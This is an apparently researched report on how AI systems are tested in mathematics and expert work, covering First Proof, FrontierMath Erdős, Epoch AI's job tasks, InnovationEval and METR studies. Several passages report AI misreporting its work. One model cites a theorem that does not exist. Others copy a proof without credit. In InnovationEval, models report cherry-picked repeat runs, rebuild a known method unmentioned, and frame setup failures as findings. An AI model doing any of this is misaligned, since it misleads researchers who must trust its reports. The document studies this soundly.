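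ProofCouncil, the UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro all adapted an argument from a paper by Schwartz. ProofCouncil followed the paper line by line in places, even using its labels T, B, D and H, but never cited it. The UCLA solution used the same labels and cited two much earlier authors but not Schwartz. One referee, evidently Schwartz, found this "pretty shocking". ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited the paper, but only as background to the second half of its proof, although it was the first half that followed the paper closely.

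All three solutions passed with minor revisions because they were correct and the rules did not let referees mark a correct proof any lower for its references. Abouzaid and colleagues write that a human who submitted such work "would have been flagged for plagiarism". The referees rejected Momus's solution, which openly named Schwartz's theorem but wrongly treated it as settling the question.

Problem 2 is therefore weak evidence that AI can find the kind of idea that took Schwartz about four years, on and off. It is better evidence that AI can recognize a relevant proof and adapt it to a setting where it does not directly apply, as the three systems did. Schwartz expected that a good graduate student who knew the earlier solution could do this fairly quickly. ProofCouncil also contributed its own construction from six triangles, which surprised the referees. But a mathematician who relied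 on these write-ups would have unknowingly claimed Schwartz's ideas as new, as Guruswami and Gopalan nearly did with Alon's proof when GPT-5 reproduced it.

Problem 4, by Guth, is to prove that if a map from one four-dimensional box onto another does not enlarge any two-dimensional area, then the sides of the boxes must satisfy certain inequalities. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro began with a "Quoted Theorem" that was essentially the result it had to prove, and attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Guth. That paper contains no such statement. One referee wrote that the solution "trivially deduces the desired theorem from the one it hallucinated".

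All three referees noticed, as specialists would. A reader from another field would have seen a precise reference to a real paper by the right author, followed by a valid deduction.

The other systems failed Problem 4 in more ordinary ways. The UCLA harness proved a weaker theorem that follows from standard facts. Momus stated two inequalities that cannot be right, because doubling every length multiplies one side by 16 and the other by 32. ProofCouncil's solution made progress beyond the existing literature and included a clear statement that it had not proved the result. All four solutions received a "reject" verdict, but only ProofCouncil's would have been much use to someone working on the problem.

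The wording of the prompt may have contributed to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's fabrication. The prompt, supplied by Mehtaab Sawhney, who was by then at OpenAI, included the instruction "do not return until a complete proof is achieved". A model that follows this literally cannot report that it is stuck. However, nobody tested other wordings, and the model also cited sources wrongly on problems it solved.

Referees found missing or wrong references in nine of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten solutions. On Problem 3, ChatGPT and the UCLA harness relied on two lemmas that do not appear in the sources they cited. One of ChatGPT's lemmas was close to a conjecture that is still open. The referees also noticed a wider pattern of proving routine steps in great detail and then dismissing the hardest step as a "standard argument", which could leave an important gap among long passages of correct mathematics.

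AI systems can do some of the checking themselves, but not reliably. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, ran a version of their harness, Ansatz, in which the models that wrote the arguments also judged them. The models rejected 3 of 831 intermediate results. A separate reviewing model then checked 206 of the accepted results and rejected 20. The 206 were not a random sample, so the true error rate could be higher or lower, and the reviewer, also an AI, could be wrong too. But the re-review led the team to withdraw one of the seven solutions it had credited to this version.

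The same team reports ten passes on the June problems for its full system, in a September run. This result is not comparable with ProofCouncil's six, because models rather than referees assessed the proofs and one of the ten passes was a partial answer to Problem 3. The team also let the system continue on two problems after its time had run out. The human solutions had been public for three months, although the systems had no web access during the run and so could not look them up.

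### The third batch

In October 2026, First Proof tested five systems on ten new problems, this time with solutions of up to 12 pages. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the entrants, which for the first time included one from Anthropic and one built on an open-weight model, meaning a model that anyone can download and run. Jiang and colleagues reproduce the scores:

| System | Main models | Web search | Correct |
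|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 | Yes | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, with a single prompt | GPT-6 Astra | Yes | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Yes | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | No | 0 |

Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. According to a press release from First Proof (2026), ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra's $36, down by about 40% and 70% from the comparable runs in June. GPT-6 Astra solved as many problems in October as ProofCouncil did in June by the most favorable count, at about a hundredth of the cost. ProofCouncil solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra in October, at an additional cost of over $900 each. First Proof worries that such costs could make access to computing a barrier to basic research.

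The press release says that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than before. ProofCouncil's gain is based on its June score of seven, and would be three if based on the official score of six. The improvement is also less certain than it looks, because First Proof uses new problems each time and ten problems are too few to measure a success rate precisely. The fall in cost is easier to establish because it doesn't depend on a referee's judgment.

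The organizers had also changed the scoring. Referees now graded correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work separately. Correctness ran from −1 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as correct and zero for a problem left blank. Suppose for simplicity that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. A system with probability *q* of being right can then expect

*q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1

from submitting, which is positive only if *q* is above one half. The organizers wanted systems to stay silent rather than bluff.

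Siege left five problems blank and solved three of the other five. Its success rate was three out of ten across all the problems, but three out of five is more relevant to whether a proof it submits can be trusted. GPT-6 Astra submitted solutions to all ten and got seven right, so in this small sample, leaving problems blank did not make Siege's submissions more reliable than Astra's. Siege had no web search, so the comparison does not isolate the difference between the underlying models.

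Humanize's run cost about $2,000, but every solution contained major errors. The referees judged it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. That would put it about ten months behind the leading models, whereas in May Epoch AI had measured a lag of about four months for open-weight models across general benchmarks. However, one entrant is weak evidence about all open-weight models, and the harness may be partly at fault, since MerLean, which used GPT-6 Astra as one of its two models, solved three fewer problems than Astra did by itself. First Proof plans to test open-weight systems separately in January 2027 to find out how they fail.

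Citations had improved but were still weak. The referees found them adequate in 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions and in 7 of ProofCouncil's, so a harness can correct some of its model's faults. The writing was still poor, and a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received a negative average score for exposition. In October, a mathematician could have trusted most of ProofCouncil's proofs but would still have had to trace the sources and rewrite much of the text before publishing them.

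Even a perfect score on First Proof would leave much of mathematics untested. Abouzaid and colleagues consider the search for interesting conjectures and the right definitions at least as important as proof, and say they have no concrete proposal for testing AI on it. In First Proof's problems, that work is already done. Four of the ten problems in June even included the answer, because they asked for a proof of a stated result. On two of the others, Momus spent its effort trying to prove something false. Mathematicians run the same risk whenever they work on an unanswered question.

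## Testing AI on open problems with a fixed list and budget

Unlike First Proof's organizers, testers who use open problems don't need to keep solutions secret. Solving an open problem also gives mathematicians something new, whereas an AI that got a perfect score on the older FrontierMath problems would only reproduce what their authors already knew.

In May and July 2026, AI models settled two famous open problems. Nobody outside the companies could tell how often the models failed at such problems, so Epoch AI and Thomas Bloom set up a test with a fixed list and a fixed budget.

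### Two famous conjectures

The first result concerns a puzzle that Erdős posed in 1946. Draw *n* dots on a sheet of paper. How many pairs of dots can be exactly one inch apart? A row of dots gives *n* − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős found that a grid with carefully chosen spacing does better, with about

n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where *C* is a constant. As *n* grows, C/log log n shrinks toward zero, so the exponent creeps back toward 1. Erdős conjectured that in every arrangement the exponent must do the same.

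On May 20, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved this unit distance conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model's arrangements have at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin of Princeton University then showed that δ can be 0.014. The exponent for Erdős's grid shrinks toward 1 as *n* grows, so the model's arrangements eventually have more pairs. If *C* were 1, the grid would have more pairs under these formulas until *n* had more than 10³⁰ digits.

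The model's proof uses algebraic number theory, which seemed to have little to do with dots on paper. Outside mathematicians checked it and wrote a companion paper. People substantially improved on the result within weeks, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that related techniques solved other important problems within days. OpenAI says it was testing the model on "a collection of Erdős problems" and had not aimed it at this one, but the announcement does not give the collection's size.

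The second result concerns polynomial maps, which move each point of space to a new point using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space around a point, and it is zero where the map crushes space flat. According to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates in its current form from 1939, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. Such a map would never send two different points to the same place.

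On July 19, Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample that he had found with Claude Fable 5, after the mathematician Akhil Mathew suggested the problem. If *u* stands for 1 + *xy*, the map sends the point (x, y, z) to a point with these coordinates:

- first: u³z + y²u(3u + 1)
- second: y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(3u + 1)
- third: 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends both (1, −1, 5) and (0, 2, −16) to (0, 2, 0), which a reader can check by hand. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the whole result with Isabelle, a proof-checking program similar to Lean. The counterexample refutes the conjecture in three or more dimensions but does not settle the two-dimensional case.

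Some mathematicians were less impressed because the counterexample explains little. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) quotes Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University, a founder of First Proof: "You want to learn something from the answer." Mathew similarly said that people can check the map but cannot yet explain why it works.

Neither announcement included the number of problems attempted. When OpenAI announced ten more results on August 1, it said each had cost less than $2,000, but the programmer Willison (2026) noticed that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

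### How FrontierMath Erdős works

In August 2026, Bloom's website listed 1,217 Erdős problems, of which 652 were unsolved. Bloom had objected to people using the whole list as a benchmark, because the problems vary hugely in difficulty and many of those that AI had solved were obscure questions with routine solutions. For FrontierMath Erdős, he picked the 68 he considered most difficult and interesting. Each had to be a problem whose solution, if found by a person, would be worth a paper in a high-level journal. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives Bloom's rough estimate that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this caliber.

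Bloom admits that the selection is a matter of taste. But he made it before the test, so he can't have called a problem important because an AI solved it.

Adamczewski and Bloom needed a way to grade answers to problems that nobody had solved. They stated each problem in Lean as a conjecture, which a model must either prove or disprove. A few problems did not fit this format easily. One is to find how many colors it takes to color the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same color. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark has a separate conjecture for each number. Proving one of them would settle all three, so a single discovery would add more than four percentage points to a model's score.

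Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture. It works without human help on a computer with no internet access. The computer has Lean, algebra software and 476,000 mathematics papers, none later than 2022. The model can delegate parts of the work to other copies of itself. The attempt ends when the model proves or disproves the conjecture, spends $300 or reaches 72 hours of working time.

A separate program called Comparator checks the proof. It rejects any proof that relies on extra assumptions, and it runs every step through Lean's kernel again. It also compares the statement the model proved with a trusted copy. Otherwise a model could pass by proving something that merely resembles the conjecture, or by redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivially true.

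### Matching the Lean statement to the question

Comparator can confirm that a model proved the trusted Lean statement, but not that the statement means the same as Erdős's question. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted the same limit in its report on OpenAI's ten results from August, which also came with Lean proofs.

A one-digit error can spoil a statement. The Erdős–Straus conjecture, one of the 68, states that for every whole number *n* greater than 2, the fraction 4/n is the sum of three different fractions of the form 1/x. If someone translating it into Lean mistakenly wrote "greater than 1", a model could disprove the Lean version with n = 2, because 4/2 is 2 and three different fractions of this form add up to at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, which is less than 2. Lean would correctly accept the disproof, but the real conjecture would remain open.

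Only a person who understands the question can rule out such errors. For 50 of the 68 conjectures, Adamczewski and Bloom used statements from Formal Conjectures, a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. When the library had several versions of a problem, Bloom chose the one that represented it best. AI wrote the other 18 statements, and Bloom compared each with the original problem. At the launch, Epoch AI warned that its staff were not Lean experts and that errors might remain, and said it was looking for more expert reviewers.

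People are likely to notice an error that makes a conjecture too easy, because a very short proof of a famous problem looks suspicious. An error that makes a conjecture harder than the real one is more difficult to notice, because people only see models fail. Undetected errors are therefore more likely to lower scores than to raise them.

Sometimes the original question is ambiguous. Erdős problem 741 involves the "density" of a set of whole numbers, which is the share of numbers up to some limit that belong to the set, as the limit grows. For some sets this share never settles. If it keeps swinging between 20% and 60%, the set has a lower density of 20% and an upper density of 60%, but no exact density. An earlier AI system disproved one part of problem 741 for exact density and proved the same part for upper density. The lower-density version is still open, though Bloom's website now marks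 the problem as solved.

That system had tried all 353 formal statements of Erdős problems available at the time and settled nine of them. The nine statements belong to seven problems, because some are parts or variants of the same problem. Adamczewski and Bloom consider only four of the seven unambiguously solved. A headline could therefore have reported nine, seven or four solved problems, even though all nine Lean proofs are valid.

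### The first results

Epoch AI published the first scores on September 1, 2026. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, or 3%. Two other OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0%, as did Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1.

One of the problems Astra solved, number 126, is about the sums of all pairs drawn from *n* different whole numbers. The question is how many different prime numbers must divide at least one of these sums. In 1934 Erdős and Paul Turán proved that the count grows at least as fast as the logarithm of *n*, and Erdős later asked for any improvement on this rate. Astra proved that the count grows at least as fast as the square root of *n*, which is much faster than the logarithm.

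The other, number 74, is about networks of points and links. Coloring a network means giving each point a color so that linked points have different colors. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a network could need infinitely many colors even if every finite part of it came very close to needing only two. Astra proved that if the parts come close enough, three colors always suffice.

A difference of two problems seems too small to rank the models. If two equally good models solved two problems between them, a given one of them would have about a one in four chance of solving both. But Epoch AI also gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets or a different setup:

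| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, always for less than $300. A model as good as Astra at these two problems would almost certainly have solved them in the official run, so bad luck alone doesn't explain why the other four models failed.

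Problem 1 nearly counted toward the official score as well. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI measured Astra's spending at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. This let Astra spend well over $500 on each problem. Epoch AI later excluded the disproof of problem 1, the only solution that had cost more than $300 at Astra's real prices. The correction is imperfect because Astra had paced its work by a budget that looked larger than it was.

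Erdős called problem 1 "perhaps my first serious problem" and dated it to 1931, when he was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two selections have the same sum. The powers of two have this property, as in {1, 2, 4, 8}, but so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of *n* numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra showed that no such fraction exists. The best earlier construction had brought the largest number down to about 22% of 2ⁿ.

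### Seventeen solved problems

According to Epoch AI's page for the benchmark, someone had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29, 2026:

| Source of the solution | Problems | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| First official run | 2 | $300 and 72 hours, one attempt |
| Epoch AI's extra attempts, also published on September 1 | 3 | Larger and varying |
| Solutions after September 1 | 12 | No common budget |

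Many of the last 12 solutions came from OpenAI's large release of proofs in October. The total of 17 includes any solution by anyone, with or without AI, so "AI scores 25% on FrontierMath Erdős" would overstate what AI has done. Astra's 3% needs to be reported with its date and budget because it could otherwise understate what AI can do. On September 1, Epoch AI described AI breakthroughs on problems like these as "real but still fairly uncommon". Repeating that in November without mentioning the last 12 solutions would have understated AI's progress.

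The solutions are now public, so future models may learn them in training. For every model Epoch AI had tested by late October, the training data ends in June 2026 or earlier, before the first solution appeared. For later models, Epoch AI can drop the solved problems and compare all models on the rest. This will make the test harder, since the problems solved first were probably among the easiest for AI. On the 51 problems still open at the end of October, Astra's score from the first run would be 0%.

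### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Epoch AI had already launched a different test of AI on unsolved problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems, which began in January 2026 with 14 problems and had 50 by the end of July. A model must produce a concrete object or a method for constructing one, rather than a Lean proof, and a computer program written for that problem checks it. One problem asks for a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have a particular pattern of symmetries, known as M₂₃. Checking a candidate is quick, but according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, nobody knew how to find one, even with a very large computer search.

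The benchmark also grades problems by importance, which FrontierMath Erdős does not. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines four levels:

- *Moderately interesting*: at least two teams have worked on the problem, and it is at least ten years old.
- *Solid result*: a strong researcher would be happy to produce work like this regularly.
- *Major advance*: most people in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note.
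- *Breakthrough*: most mathematicians in any area would want to know.

Epoch AI runs each new model four times on each problem. If the checking program accepts an answer, a mathematician has to confirm it before it counts as a solution. Epoch AI then retires the problem, so models do not get percentage scores.

Without Lean, a model gets credit for good mathematics even if it cannot write a formal proof. But a program can confirm only that an object works, not that no such object exists, so a problem has no acceptable answer if the object doesn't exist. Epoch AI estimates that this affects 10% to 40% of the problems, so even a perfect mathematician could not solve them all. FrontierMath Erdős largely avoids this difficulty because a model can disprove a false conjecture.

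The checking programs can also be wrong. In July, Epoch AI removed two problems because their programs would not have recognized correct solutions reliably enough. OpenAI is the only company that has bought access to the programs. The programs contain no solutions to memorize, but OpenAI can use them to test as many attempts as it likes. The terms require a buyer to report successes, but if it reports only those, outsiders can't calculate its success rate.

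Grading problems in advance was supposed to prevent arguments about their importance after an AI had solved one, but it worked badly for the first solution. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* congratulated Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, who had used GPT-5.4 Pro to solve a "moderately interesting" problem about hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points. Epoch AI later removed the problem because it decided in hindsight that it was not notable enough. That decision may well be right, but skeptics and enthusiasts both have reason to distrust a grade that changes after the AI succeeds.

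Assigning credit is also difficult. When a team that used AI found the polynomial for M₂₃, one member said that it would be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI contributions. Epoch AI first counted this as a human solution. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, the organization introduced a "human + AI" label in September for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI. It suggests counting these as AI solutions if an analysis allows only two categories, which reverses its earlier policy. Such a change can increase the number of problems counted as solved by AI even when no new problems have been solved.

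In January, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think showed little promise on the pilot problems and sometimes stopped working on a problem after identifying it as open. By August, AI had solved 3 of the 50 problems, mostly less interesting ones, according to Understanding AI.

### New ideas or old ones

A valid proof of an open conjecture may still rely on known ideas. In comments published in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Bloom writes that AI had so far made progress with existing techniques, "often in creative and unexpected ways". Mathematicians are so specialized that they miss many useful connections between fields, and AI is good at finding them. For example, number theorists knew the tools used in the unit distance proof well, but nobody had successfully applied them to this problem. Bloom asks whether AI can also invent a technique when the existing ones are not enough.

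Much good human mathematics also combines known ideas, so this is no reason to dismiss the results, but it does make a count of solved problems weak evidence of originality. Problem 548, a conjecture about networks from 1962, turned out to have a "surprisingly short and elegant" proof that people had missed for six decades. Astra's proof for problem 571 is much harder, and Bloom expects people to need some time to work out how it relates to earlier research. For problem 126, Astra's four successful attempts contained three apparently distinct arguments. This suggests that it was not reproducing a single hidden source, but it is not evidence that any of the ideas were new.

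### What a larger budget would change

The extra attempts cost far more per solution than the official run, which solved two problems for roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 each. Epoch AI spent over $220,000 on all attempts, which together solved five problems, or at least $44,000 each. Of the 63 problems that Astra never solved, 56 had two to five completed attempts each, for a total of 172.

Astra may be able to solve some of the 56 problems despite these failures. It solved problems 548 and 571 in one attempt out of three, and at that rate it would fail three times in a row about 30% of the time. Some of the 56 could easily be problems of this kind, though for others, more attempts of the same sort might never help.

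The $300 budget also has to cover writing the proof in Lean. OpenAI's proof for the unit distance problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing, but the Lean version needed 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the proof relied on. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) estimates that AI companies spent an average of $110 on solving an open problem and $940 on writing the solution in Lean. These estimates are rough. They come from only 9 and 49 problems, respectively, and exclude outliers such as the Navier–Stokes problem, which cost about $2.7 million to solve. But if they are approximately right, the budget was often large enough to find a proof but too small to formalize it, and the 3% understates Astra's mathematical ability.

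A model also gets no credit for partial progress. Comparator would reject a proof that an Erdős conjecture implies an even more famous open problem, though mathematicians would value the proof because it would explain why the conjecture is so hard.

### Whether the list represents mathematics

A score on this list does not estimate how much of mathematics AI can do, because Erdős liked easily stated problems about whole numbers and networks, and Bloom chose from them according to his own interests. Seven of the 68 concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers in which every pair has a different sum, and one good idea could conceivably settle all seven. The list also leaves out any question that would take long definitions to state in Lean.

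FrontierMath: Open Problems covers more fields but favors questions whose answer is a concrete object. Dan Romik of the University of California, Davis, who helped select the problems, notes that a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis could have qualified but a proof could not. He also expected that, for at least a year, AI's breakthroughs would mostly be counterexamples and rare objects. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis that November.

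Binder ranked open problems by how often mathematicians mention them in the titles and abstracts of papers, a method that depends less on one person's taste. AI, or people with heavy AI help, resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months before December 2026, whereas about 1% of the leading problems were solved each year from 1975 to 2025. Explicit counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300, compared with a quarter of the results people found over the previous decade. This is good evidence against the idea that AI succeeds mainly at finding counterexamples.

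Binder's ranking has no fixed budget or record of failed attempts, so it measures how quickly problems are being solved but not how likely a model is to solve the next one. It also favors problems well known enough to have a searchable name. Most questions that come up in a mathematician's daily work have no name, and they appear on neither Binder's list nor Bloom's.

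## Whether solving problems carries over to expert work

Anyone who gives an AI a well-stated problem has already done part of an expert's job. For FrontierMath Erdős, Thomas Bloom decided which questions were worth asking, and a program checks whether each proof is correct. Most experts have to choose the questions and check the answers themselves. They also have to gather the facts an answer depends on and deal with the people who want it.

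A medical exam question about a headache gives the patient's age, the stiff neck and the sudden onset of the pain, so a student only has to name the condition. A real patient may not mention the stiff neck until a doctor asks, and may then ignore the doctor's advice.

Benchmark designers have a practical reason to leave these things out. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) points out that a test needs tidy tasks with clear answers if it has to run quickly and often. Its example is GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic tasks from jobs across the US economy. GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on GDPval by February 2026, but AI's effect on the economy was still muted. The muted effect alone is weak evidence against the models, since companies can take years to adopt a technology that works.

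Some benchmarks include more of what expert work involves. APEX-Agents, for example, has tasks written by investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. According to Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us*, each task comes with many irrelevant files, so the model has to find the facts that matter. But someone else still chooses the question and specifies what a good answer contains.

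### Epoch AI's own work

No model met Epoch AI's standard for employees on any task in the November 2026 test. Hong graded the work of all six models by hand, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The two leaders roughly tie on Epoch AI's general index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, so their index scores did not reflect this 17-point gap.

An earlier round, in October, had the same aim and used 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and the design of research projects (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account, and had one attempt at each task without human help. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the top score, 65%. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's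 best model gained 17 points in about a month and OpenAI's gained nothing.

The models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis. In November, two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. The models did worse when the task left more to their judgment. On research tasks they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. Hong and colleagues describe an example from October in which GPT-6 Astra, while running a pilot experiment, allowed the models it was studying too few tokens, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, whereas a careful researcher would have suspected the setup first.

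In the November test, the models also preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a particular problem because many harnesses rely on a model to choose the best of several drafts, and a model with this bias may choose a worse one.

A score of 82% doesn't mean that AI can do 82% of the job. The graders used a list of requirements for each task, and a task is fit to hand over only if the result meets all of them. Suppose that a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each one independently with probability *p*. Its chance of meeting them all is

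*p*²⁰,

which is 2% for *p* = 0.82, 36% for *p* = 0.95 and 82% for *p* = 0.99. Real requirements are not independent, and the last few may be much the hardest. But the formula shows how a model could improve a great deal without completing a single task, and then complete many of them after a further small improvement.

The finding that no model passed any task also excludes making a basic chart, a task Epoch AI had removed because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. The staff now partly automate that step. If testers drop a task once AI can do it, the remaining tasks will always make AI look unable to do the job. A fair summary of Epoch AI's experience would include the chart task.

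Having one attempt and no help is also harder than the staff's own working conditions, since they comment on each other's drafts. In an earlier, smaller trial in February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, gave Claude Opus 4.5 the data for an article and then about forty comments over two rounds. The revised article still had so many small errors that he would rather have started from scratch.

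AI did no better on Ho's other two tasks. Claude Code built a working website for an economic model with more than forty parameters, but many of the site's predictions were far from the real model's. ChatGPT's browser agent copied the text of a finished article onto the publishing site Substack and then made up the footnotes. Ho spent only 30 to 60 minutes on each task, so someone with more practice might have got better results. He thought AI had a 5% to 10% chance of completing each task on the first try by the end of 2026.

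Epoch AI wrote the tasks, set the standard and graded the results, and few workplaces resemble an AI research group. The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, with 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. When it came out in late 2025, the best AI agent did acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. Scale AI, one of its makers, found that 45.6% of the failed submissions were below professional quality and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, such as a video that cut off early or an empty folder.

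The 2.5% figure is now out of date. In July 2026, the newsletter Import AI (2026) pointed to an update from the Center for AI Safety titled "A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation". Four months later, a commenter under Epoch AI's October results still cited 2.5% as the best agent's score, without giving a date.

### Research from start to finish

Tests of research ability usually supply the question and often a measure of success. In October 2026, Epoch AI published early results from InnovationEval, which supplies only a goal. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe how the testers choose a recent paper that improved the training of AI models, then find models trained before it was published. They ask each model to invent a training method and compare the gain with the paper's. The model has to come up with ideas, write the code, run experiments, interpret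 the results and decide when to stop.

The first paper was on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips and no internet access. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower, so it achieved only 15% in the same amount of time. Sol seems to have achieved even that by copying earlier methods it had access to.

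Both models also overstated their results by repeating almost identical training runs and reporting the best one. If someone runs a useless technique ten times and reports only the best result, that result will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations too good. In its notes, Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model. It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. The reviewers could not tell how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion, but either way a person had to check every result.

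Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training did better but still fell short. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning it in its write-up. Coming up with a good idea was therefore only part of the difficulty, since a model that already had one still struggled to make it work.

No person attempted the same task, which weakens the comparison. SDPO worked, and researchers publish ideas that work far more readily than ideas that fail. A competent researcher asked to invent a training method with the same computing budget might well have ended up with nothing too. But a good researcher would not have presented lucky repeats as progress. The test is also based on a single paper so far, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models score far better on it than models from a year ago would have.

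METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Where skill at problems does carry over

The same METR study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), contains some of the best evidence that AI can do expert work. On its coding and optimization tasks, the leading public models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks. Optimization here means measurably improving something, such as a program's speed.

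METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks and summarizes a model's ability as a *time horizon*, which is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on a new set of harder tasks, and METR estimated that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

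Finishing well-specified programs is a large part of a professional programmer's work. For that part, the evidence that AI has reached expert level is about as good as such evidence gets, because METR gave people and models the same work. Grouping these results with exam scores would understate them.

METR warns against applying its time horizons to other jobs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls its tasks "much 'cleaner' than real economically valuable labor", which usually involves other people and has no automatic score. In METR's earlier studies, agents did worse on messier tasks. Their results also dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests, which can miss problems such as code that is hard to maintain.

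The way models are trained may partly explain the difference. AI companies improve their models by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding success, which is easy in mathematics and coding because a computer can check the result. It is much harder when success is ill-defined or takes years to show, as with the choice of a research direction. The November study found that the models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score, so training better explains why progress on those tasks is slower than why it would stop.

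Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study from earlier in November, which suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If so, models can greatly help a research group even when they can't do its job unaided, because staff can pick the tasks that suit a model and discard bad output.

Ethan Mollick judged Claude Fable 5.2 more favorably than Epoch AI did. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) says the model is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer. He asked for something impressive to show his readers, and from that one prompt Fable made a video with a twist at the end, which he puts at about the level of a human expert. He still finds areas where the model falls well behind people, but says simple errors are no longer the problem.

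The video is a demonstration, and Mollick invited the model to choose its own subject, which an employer rarely does. But his judgment also draws on a good deal of other use, and it fits Epoch AI's figures better than one might expect, because work that meets 82% of an employer's requirements can be expert in most respects and still need revision. Mollick's definition excludes interacting with other people, and he notes that most actual jobs fall outside it.

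### Experienced programmers with and without AI

Most people use AI as an assistant, so it matters whether experts do better with AI than without it. In the best-known trial, experienced programmers did worse with it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, which was run for METR. The 16 programmers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

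The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterward they still believed it had saved 20%. This misjudgment may be the trial's most useful finding, because many claims about AI at work rest only on users' estimates of their own speed.

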